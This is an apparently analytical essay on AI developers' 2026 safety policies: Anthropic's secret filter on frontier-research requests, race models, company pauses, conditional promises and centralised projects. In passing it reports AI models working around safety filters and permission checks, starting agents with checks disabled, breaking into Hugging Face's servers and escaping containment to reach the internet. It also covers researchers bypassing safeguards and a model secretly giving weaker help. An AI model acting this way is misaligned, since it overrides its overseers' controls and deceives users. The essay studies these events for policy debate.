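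A developer could adopt nearly the same rule for safety, security or profit, so the rule itself is weak evidence of the motive. Transformer quotes an X user who made this point about Anthropic in general, saying that what it would do out of sincere concern for safety often looks just like what it would do to entrench its own power. The policy has no route for careful rivals, which is some evidence that commercial interest shaped it. Its narrow scope is some evidence the other way, since Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing products of any kind, while the filter targets only frontier model development.

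Transformer argues that the motive should matter less than who decides. Anthropic alone currently decides which research is too close to the frontier, and the researchers affected can't appeal to anyone outside the company. Transformer also sees disadvantages in the obvious alternative, which is for a government to force a company to sell to its competitors. Companies don't normally have to help their rivals, and a duty to supply every developer would include the reckless ones. But a company that cites safety as its reason for refusing can reasonably be expected to base each refusal on safety.

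### Where does frontier development begin?

Building a frontier model is hard to distinguish from studying one. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, for example, trained several models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data would prevent them from learning about biological threats. This requires much the same kind of software as training a commercial model. A filter that checks only a few files of code may be unable to detect that the purpose is safety research, or that the finished model will be small.

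Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, complained that the policy would also hold back medical research that depends on AI. Anthropic answered that the filter has a narrow target and shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research, but its guide for programmers acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger it. The filter also flagged some tasks when Anthropic evaluated Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on. Anthropic had Opus 5 complete those tasks and noted that the substitutions probably lowered the scores.

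A filter can classify almost every request correctly and still be wrong about most of those it flags, because few requests come from people building frontier models. Suppose 100 of every million requests do. The filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 5,000 of the others, or about 200 requests. It then flags about 290 requests in a million, close to the 0.03 per cent of traffic that Anthropic expected its own filter to affect, but 69 per cent of those flags are mistakes. Anthropic published its estimate without saying how much of the affected traffic would be harmless, so outsiders can't tell whether the real filter does better than this hypothetical one.

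Wrongly flagging a request does little harm as long as the user sees that it has happened. The user gets a notice and a decent answer from Opus 5. They may have to pay twice, because Anthropic charges for refusals in this category even when Fable has produced no output. Anthropic says this discourages attacks on its safeguards and that false positives are rarest in the categories it bills. Wrong flags do more harm to researchers who work near the boundary every day, many of whom work on safety. A verified access route like the one for biology would help them and would be easier to run than one for rival companies.

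### Why Anthropic hid the limit

Anthropic kept the safeguard secret because people can probe a visible one, according to the company's explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). An attacker who sees a notice learns that the filter caught that wording, and can change the wording until the notice disappears. A visible filter therefore has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter can have a narrower target, so Anthropic said it could release Fable 5 sooner and with very few false positives.

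The worry about probing was realistic. Transformer reports that researchers at the AI Security Institute found ways past Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours, and within days were close to a method that would work on almost any request. Making the limit visible also had a drawback, because Anthropic warned at the same time that users might see more false positives.

But an invisible mistake does more harm than a visible one. In the example above, the 200 people the filter wrongly flags can complain if they get a notice, and Anthropic can use their complaints to improve the filter. Without a notice, they don't know anything has happened. Someone who gets a refusal can also try another model, while someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it. If a researcher used Fable to compare two training methods and it quietly did a worse job on one of them, the published result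 could be wrong, and other people might rely on it.

Secrecy also affected many more people than the filter did. The filter would have weakened the answers to perhaps one request in 3,000, but anyone who used Fable for machine learning had to wonder whether a poor answer had been weakened deliberately. Even researchers whom Anthropic never flagged would have had to check Fable's answers more carefully or use another model.

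The harm from secrecy would also have grown over time, because outsiders could not have checked whether the limit stayed narrow. Anthropic could have extended it to other topics, deliberately or by retraining the filter badly, and users would have noticed only that Fable was sometimes disappointing. Davidson and colleagues fear AI systems that appear to serve their users while secretly serving someone else. Anthropic's limit was far milder, and the company disclosed it in advance, but a model designed to give less help than it appears to give is still a small example of the same problem.

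Secrecy might be justified if even a few successful attackers would cause a disaster. That case is stronger for biological weapons than for training software, yet Anthropic's biology filter was visible from the start. Here, secrecy mainly allowed a quicker release, and Anthropic concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Once people know about a hidden limit, a competent rival can test for it, for example by asking for programs whose speed it can measure. But a rival that has never seen Fable's best work might find it hard to tell what was missing, so the hidden limit would still have had some effect.

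The visible restriction on cybersecurity and biology drew a different response. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called those filters frustrating for users but accepted that Anthropic had the right to use them and was being consistent. Willison welcomed the end of secret refusals for frontier AI development but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing such requests altogether.

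### What if only the leader had to stop?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was denying others something it kept for itself. He proposed the opposite rule in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard wrote that by definition the frontier would then not advance, and that the rule would also prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. He doesn't want to slow down recursive self-improvement himself, but he argued that a company that does, and has the best model, should make sure it can't use that model itself.

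Howard's rule can be tested on the example from the previous section. Developers A and B have equally good staff and the same number of chips, and each level of model speeds up their research as much as before. In month 0, A has just reached level 3 and B has just reached level 2. Under the rule, A has to work with a model one level below its best, while B can use A's best model as soon as it exists. A counts as the leader until B passes it. The table gives the months in which each developer reaches levels 4, 5 and 6.

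| Who uses A's best model for research | A reaches levels 4, 5 and 6 | B reaches levels 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 4, 7, 9 | 9, 12, 14 |
| A and B | 4, 7, 9 | 7, 9, 10 |
| Only B (Howard's rule) | 5, 9, 11.9 | 7.3, 9.8, 11.8 |

Howard is right about the gap. If only A uses its best model, B stays five months behind. Under Howard's rule, B catches up and overtakes A by a day or two just before month 12.

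The frontier still advances, however. The first level 6 model arrives in month 11.8 instead of month 9, so the rule only delays it by almost three months. A keeps improving with its people and its older model, while B uses A's best model to catch up with A and then overtake it. The ban then applies to B, and A can use B's model. Howard's "by definition" claim would hold only if the leader stopped frontier research completely and no follower could ever overtake it. If B had far fewer chips, it might stay behind, but A would still advance.

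Even the delay could shrink as B catches up, because A could rent B's model, which would be nearly as good as the one A may not use. A could also avoid the rule by keeping its best model unreleased, since public rankings don't include models that no outsider has tested. If the rule covered unreleased models, A would have to give others access as soon as a model was finished, possibly before testing whether it was safe.

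Howard's rule would also bring about what Anthropic says it fears, because every developer, however careless, would get the best available help with its research. And if two developers are only days apart, neither can spend a month on an extra safety measure without falling behind.

His criticism of Anthropic is stronger than his proposal. As the first two rows show, denying B access delays B by up to four months but doesn't delay A. Anthropic's restriction may therefore keep dangerous systems out of careless hands for longer, but it doesn't directly slow the frontier. It might slow the frontier indirectly if a leader felt less pressure to hurry when its rival was further behind. Anthropic's own research affects the frontier more directly, and Anthropic let its staff use Mythos 5 extensively before release. A company worried about the overall pace of AI development therefore has at least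 as much reason to limit its own use of its models as its customers' use.

Anthropic could reply that it has better safeguards than the developers it refuses to help, and that its restraint would only let them take the lead. That may be true of some of them, but it is a weak reason to refuse help to a careful rival, and it does not justify exempting Anthropic's own use from outside checks.

### Could anyone check the leader's own use?

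Customers can now check part of what Anthropic does. A researcher can send Fable a range of harmless requests about machine learning and count how many produce a notice. Many researchers together could find out roughly where the boundary is and whether it changes. They can't see how Anthropic's staff use the same model.

Enforcing any limit on a leading developer's own research would require someone to inspect its internal records. Anthropic already monitors internal use for misbehaviour by its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with such checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. Anthropic also has a filter that detects requests about frontier development. It could run that filter on its employees' requests and let an outside auditor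 read a random sample.

An auditor could detect frequent violations by reading a fairly small sample of internal requests. If 1 per cent of requests broke the rule, an auditor who read 500 would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If only one request in 1,000 broke it, the chance would fall to 39 per cent, and the auditor would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. Sampling works only if the records are complete. To detect copies of the model running outside the logged system, the auditor would also have to compare the records with how much computing power the company used.

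A company could follow such a rule and still defeat its purpose. It could distil its best model into a slightly weaker one that it is allowed to use, or describe research as product development, since the same training software serves both. The rule would also need an exception for safety work, and the company would then face the same unclear boundary that its customers do.

An auditor could check results as well as requests, to see whether research had slowed. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic shows that outsiders can do this if a company lets them in. But the estimate's range of uncertainty was so wide that even a large violation might not show up.

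The company should not be the only judge of such evidence. Days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. An independent auditor would have less reason to favor either conclusion. The same auditor could examine rivals that ask for unrestricted access, so that Anthropic would not have to judge its competitors' safeguards or see their secrets.

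## How much caution does a lead allow, and what have developers promised?

A developer that restrains its own research gives up part of its lead. If it loses the lead, a less careful company may build the next frontier model. How much it can restrain its research without losing the lead depends on how far ahead it is and how its rivals would react. Some developers account for this in their safety policies by making promises that depend on what their rivals do.

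### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe the problem with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so complete safety cancels out one unit of capability. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

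Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is D units ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D, so winning is worth slightly less than s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s. The runner-up therefore gains by cutting its precautions and winning if

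s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the runner-up a reason to do this, so it chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is 1 or more.

If D = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If e = 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6. The runner-up could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to it.

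Armstrong and colleagues assign every team the same level of enmity, but only the runner-up's enmity affects this calculation. A leader can therefore be more cautious if losing would be less painful for its rivals, for instance because it has credibly promised to share the benefits, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. If it seems to want to dominate everyone else, it has less room for caution.

### More teams and more information

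The model also covers races in which teams know less. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, differences in capability matter more than what a team can gain by cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
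|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams add danger here mainly because they make the race closer. The average gap between the best two teams is μ/(n + 1), which for μ = 2 falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But extra teams can slightly reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

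More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead has no particular reason to think that a small cut in safety would decide the race. This gives little reason to stop publishing test scores or letting outsiders compare companies, because most of the benefit comes from teams not knowing their own capability, and AI developers now test their models constantly. Once teams know their own capability, hiding it from rivals reduces the risk by less than one percentage point in the table's five-team cases. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

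### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that teams could differ in their enmity, be uncertain about one another, or have time to react as the race goes on. The race they describe also has a single finish, whereas AI companies release one model after another, and a company that loses its lead may regain it within months.

The formula also assumes that the teams agree about the danger. Suppose the runner-up in the example with e = 0.5 wrongly thinks it could cut its precautions and still have a 50 per cent chance of success, when the true chance is 30 per cent. Winning then seems to be worth 0.5 and losing only 0.3, so the runner-up cuts its precautions. To prevent this, the leader would have to be less careful than the formula suggests, or persuade its rival that the danger is real.

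The model also can't show whether fewer developers would be better overall. It counts a safe AI as a success for its builder even if the builder uses that AI to seize power, and it leaves out the ways developers can expose and resist one another.

### How long can a leader stop?

The formula can be converted into months. If full precautions would take M months and the leader is L months ahead, then D = L/M, and the leader can spend L/e months on safety, up to M. With a three-month lead, the leader can complete half of Bostrom's six-month safety measure if the rival has e = 1, and all of it if the rival has e = 0.5.

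A more distant rival can limit the leader more than the closest one does. A rival two months behind with e = 0.3 would leave the leader 6.7 months for safety, while a more hostile rival four months behind with e = 1 would leave it four months.

Nobody can measure e, so a cautious leader might assume that its rivals will keep going as fast as they can. In that case, each month of pause shortens the lead by a month. But rivals that depend on the leader's releases for distillation or ideas may slow down too. The table shows how many months of lead remain if a leader that is three months ahead completely stops improving its models. A negative number means that the rival is ahead.

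| What the rival does | After a six-week pause | After a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its full pace | 1.5 | −3 |
| Works at half pace throughout | 2.25 | 0 |
| Keeps its full pace until level, then works at half pace | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Keeps its full pace until level, then stops | 1.5 | 0 |

If the leader pauses but keeps selling its best model, a rival that learns from the leader's models can keep distilling that one until its own is nearly as good. The rival's dependence on the leader therefore does more to stop it from overtaking the leader than from catching up. To slow the rival immediately, the leader would also have to stop selling that model, or have a better one that it has never released.

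OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all develop frontier models without copying one another, so if the leader among them paused, it should expect the other two to continue at full speed. How much a pause by Anthropic would slow Moonshot depends on how much Moonshot relies on Claude to develop its models, which is still unclear.

### Anthropic's three kinds of delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are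 rarely more than a few months apart.

A six-week delay is half of a three-month lead. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, six weeks now brings as much progress as three months used to. But the delay probably loses less progress than that, because Anthropic's researchers can work on other things while a training run waits, and they may start it with better methods. Outsiders can hardly check how long the delay was, since they would need to know when Anthropic had originally planned to start.

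Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Suppose such a model would make research 1.25 times as fast. In those 14 days, researchers with the old model do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so the wait delays research by 2.8 days. Four such models a year would bring the total delay to about 11 days. Amodei called the wait a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and said it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

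The third delay affects customers. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The pause reduces misuse and gives distillers nothing new to copy. Anthropic can still improve its models, so the pause on its own would widen the gap between what the company has and what everyone else can use.

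### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI paused parts of its work three times between July and October 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the first, a small pause that affected a model in limited internal use. The model had been trained to work on a task for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access to the model and used what it had learned to design new tests.

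In August OpenAI announced a larger pause, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It also had early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level in hacking. SmarterX reports that the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller training runs went ahead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs also had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, and that it gave priority to moving safety and alignment work.

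OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after another containment failure in which a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September lasted about 25 days combined, a little over a quarter of a three-month lead. The company was still at the frontier in December, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results in AISI's hacking test show. A company can therefore stop important work for a few weeks and remain at the frontier. The pauses are much weaker evidence of how far a company would fall behind if it stopped for six months. They covered only some of OpenAI's work, nobody knows how good its models would have been without them, and Anthropic also delayed a training run that year.

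OpenAI's new monitoring may slow the company down more than the pauses did. SmarterX estimates that it uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI would then have to run about 17 per cent fewer copies of these models (1 − 1/1.2), which over a year is equivalent to switching them all off for two months. The effect on research would probably be smaller, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of copies.

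The monitoring also allows much shorter pauses. It should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must immediately pause the training run or test, as Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI can follow this rule whether or not it has a lead, since stopping one run for a few hours sets it back very little.

Even a developer without a clear lead may have reason to pause, because it also suffers from its own disasters, as in the model. OpenAI had no clear lead when it paused, but it had just had a serious accident. Its rivals did not immediately follow. Anthropic said in August that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

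### From an unconditional promise to a conditional one

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic replaced the policy with a very different one in February 2026. Anthropic expects that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, so it now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

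Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains three promises that depend on competitors. The most important applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic stops believing that it is well ahead.

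Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. The delay would last until Anthropic's own protections are at least as good as theirs. Finally, if a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

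Anthropic's promises don't require it to delay in a close race with a careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all within two months of a highly capable model, and one competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic isn't far enough ahead for its promise as leader to apply, and its promise to match its competitors doesn't apply because one of them is careless. Yet Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the greatest danger in close races. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could leave the careless competitor in front. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The training delay it announced in November is one use of this freedom.

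### OpenAI's and Google's conditions

OpenAI's best-known promise, made in its 2018 Charter, is to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The company said it would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

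In the race model, this is a promise to have no enmity towards a careful leader. If every rival made such a promise and the leader believed it, the leader could take full precautions even with a tiny lead. But to keep this promise, OpenAI would have to conclude that a competitor is ahead and trustworthy, and then give up a business worth a great deal to its investors. If two companies are equally close to AGI, each can say that the other won't get there first.

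In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023.

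Google DeepMind has a similar condition in the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The company argues that some protections do society little good unless all relevant developers adopt them, and says its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

| Promise | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic as leader | It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | Delays until it has a strong safety argument or believes its significant lead is gone |
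| Anthropic among careful rivals | It has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments | Delays until its protections match theirs |
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful competitor is close to building AGI first | Stops competing and helps |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax its own requirements, within limits |
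| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | May not adopt some measures itself |

Anthropic's first two promises and OpenAI's Charter add duties when certain conditions hold, while the clauses in the OpenAI and Google frameworks reduce them when competitors behave badly. These clauses are easier to invoke because one careless competitor can be enough, whereas Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only if all of them have strong protections. OpenAI's limits would at least keep two companies from repeatedly lowering their standards in response to each other, since OpenAI has to stay stricter than its competitor.

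### Who judges the lead?

Each developer decides for itself whether its conditions hold. Before its promise as leader takes effect, Anthropic must judge whether its model is highly capable, whether a competitor will soon have an equally capable one, and whether its lead is significant. It doesn't say how many months count as "soon" or "significant", and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure which case applies.

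Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of progress doubles, which is the change METR looked for, and further acceleration seems likely. In July Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

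On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

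This brings Anthropic closer to the conditions of its promise as leader, which also applies if it "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. But it would still need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That evidence seems hard to get if, as Amodei says, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would have to know about unreleased models that OpenAI and Google have good reason to hide. In the amendment, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports. On 2 December its policy page still listed version 3.4 as current.

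Anthropic's promise to delay also requires stronger evidence to take effect than to end. It takes effect only if Anthropic has clear evidence that its competitors are far behind, but it ends once Anthropic stops believing it has a lead. If Anthropic were unsure about its lead, it would therefore not have to delay in either case.

The leading developer could also recognise a dangerous situation too late. In a version of its prospectus filed on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration in its development only after it had happened. Outsiders who want to check Anthropic's judgement lack some of the most relevant evidence, because the company removed information from METR's assessment, including forecasts of how future models would score.

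An evaluator with access to several companies' unreleased models could compare them and tell each company only whether it is more than, say, three months ahead. This would not reveal anyone's methods, though a company that learned it was not far ahead might hurry. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but a comparison would require its competitors to give the same evaluators similar access.

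Anthropic could improve its promise without help from competitors. It could define a significant lead as a number of months on a public measure, and say in advance how much of that lead it would use for safety. It could also keep the promise in force until an outsider confirmed that the lead was gone. A public measure would miss unreleased models, but it would make it much harder for Anthropic to change its view of its lead when a delay became inconvenient.

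### Should a careful developer stay in front?

Conditional promises are easier to defend if keeping a careful developer at the frontier matters a great deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues that the size of the risks depends on how people build AI. Since many organisations can build it, he argues, a careful company can reduce the overall risk through what he calls a race to the top, in which it shows that good practices are possible and puts pressure on others to adopt them.

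Amodei's main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. GovAI writes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

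Amodei accepts that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He thinks the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, but still works to some extent for others. This weakens the argument for staying first rather than close behind. If a company a month or two behind can set nearly as good an example, it could spend that time on safety and lose little influence.

Anthropic also fears that someone worse would replace it as leader. In June it argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in Quartz). Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

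In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, and that this pushes others to do both. That trade would be worthwhile only if the safety practices at the top were adequate, which Mowshowitz doubts.

A hypothetical example shows what they disagree about. Suppose three developers are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, and the chance of disaster is 5 per cent if the careful one succeeds and 10 per cent if either of the others does. The overall risk is then (5 + 10 + 10)/3, or 8.3 per cent. If the careful developer left the race, the risk would rise to 10 per cent, unless the other two felt less pressure and became more careful. It would be right to leave if that brought their risk below 8.3 per cent. But if by staying it could persuade both of them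 to reduce their risk to 7 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 6.3 per cent, and leaving would have to bring their risk below that to be worthwhile.

Nobody has measured either effect. The spread of safety policies and outside evaluation supports Amodei. His critics can point to Anthropic's retreat from its unconditional promise to pause, because the company that was supposed to raise everyone's standards weakened one of its own for fear that others would not follow. This competitive pressure may not ease. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, that automating AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but Amodei announced the six-week delay a month later, so the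 company proved somewhat more willing to slow down than he had inferred.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, disagrees that careful people should work at frontier developers. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in October 2026, he argues that skilled employees speed up the race even if they dislike it, and that their presence can make a company look more responsible than it is. If they left, they could speak more freely and work for evaluators or governments, which have far fewer people who understand frontier systems.

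Resigning could also put pressure on employers in the way Amodei describes, since companies compete for talented people. But the pressure would fall mostly on companies that employ many people who care about safety. If half of Anthropic's safety researchers resigned, a less careful rival that employs few of them might gain. Companies would also have fewer people to notice problems early or build the monitoring that lets OpenAI stop a dangerous run within an hour.

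Events at OpenAI support both sides. Two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach, with no effect, and the company later dismissed three safety researchers. But OpenAI's staff also found the failures that led to the July pause. Bengio's advice therefore seems to apply more strongly to people who mainly make models more capable, or whose managers ignore their warnings, than to people who can stop a training run.

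The case for having a careful company in front similarly rests largely on its ability to slow down when necessary, which matters only if it is willing to give up some of its lead. Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest evidence so far that it will do so, but its policy does not require it to do so again while its competitors are close behind.

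## Would one government-led or international project be safer than several companies?

A company that fears losing its lead can't easily slow down. A government could reduce that fear by merging the leading companies into one project, or by closing all but one of them. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a similar programme to build AGI. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership for a different reason, to take a weapon of mass destruction away from oligarchs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy.

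### Four designs and who would control them

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) plans for a single project under the direct control of the US government, without arguing for or against one. The government might not have to buy the companies, because the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts for national defence and control who gets essential materials. The government could stop anyone else from training frontier models by reserving the most advanced chips for its own project, though it is unclear whether it could do this without Congress or the courts.

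By default, the president would control such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or block important steps, such as training a new model or giving AI systems more permissions. Technical staff would report on their models at regular intervals, after every large increase in training compute, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Either the staff or the leadership could order an emergency pause.

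Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, an American system that in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Fast warnings help only if leaders want to act, so the plan also includes internal auditors, protection for dissenters, and preparations in case someone inside the project tries to seize power. But the board would still have to enforce its decisions against the executive branch, which would run the project and its AI systems.

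In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. One model is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which an American company builds with money and subcontractors from allied countries, though the programme is notorious for delays and rising costs. The partnership would train its models in the United States, under American security. Allies would contribute money, chips, researchers or electricity in return for access to the models. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions and only notify or consult the others, who could withdraw if they disagreed.

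An international consortium would give its members more say. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose members share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. Member states could decide unanimously, by simple majority, or with votes weighted by contribution. Belfield warns that such rules could lead to deadlock or let other members outvote the United States. He also rejects a consortium that includes both the United States and China, because each might steal the models to use against the other.

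A less ambitious international plan would let companies keep developing AI. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check how well each country regulated them, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. In practice, the few countries that make these chips and the machines for producing them would have most of the power.

In the last design, several companies compete under a regulator. They have to announce large training runs in advance, show that the risks are acceptable, protect the weights and let outsiders test each model before release. The regulator can enforce these rules by limiting how many chips a company may accumulate.

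| Design | Who builds the models | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| National project | One government programme | The president, or a board if Congress gives it binding powers |
| Allied partnership | Companies working with the US and its allies | Mainly the US government |
| International consortium | A joint laboratory | The member states |
| Regulated companies | Several competing companies | Each company, subject to the regulator's approval |

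Belfield ranks three of the options on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tests its AI thoroughly before use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Avoids conflict between states | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Its owner is unlikely to misuse it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
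| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are Belfield's own judgement. If all seven properties counted equally, the ranks would add up to 16 for companies, 16 for a national project and 10 for the allied partnership, where the lowest total is best. But the partnership comes last on feasibility, and its advantage over a national project depends on how much the allies could restrain the US government in practice.

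Allies could hinder a US-led project quite effectively by withdrawing before a model is trained, because a Dutch company, ASML, makes essential equipment for chip production and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips. Once a finished model is running in the United States, an ally that withdraws could slow the next model but not take back the existing one. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

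### The effect on racing

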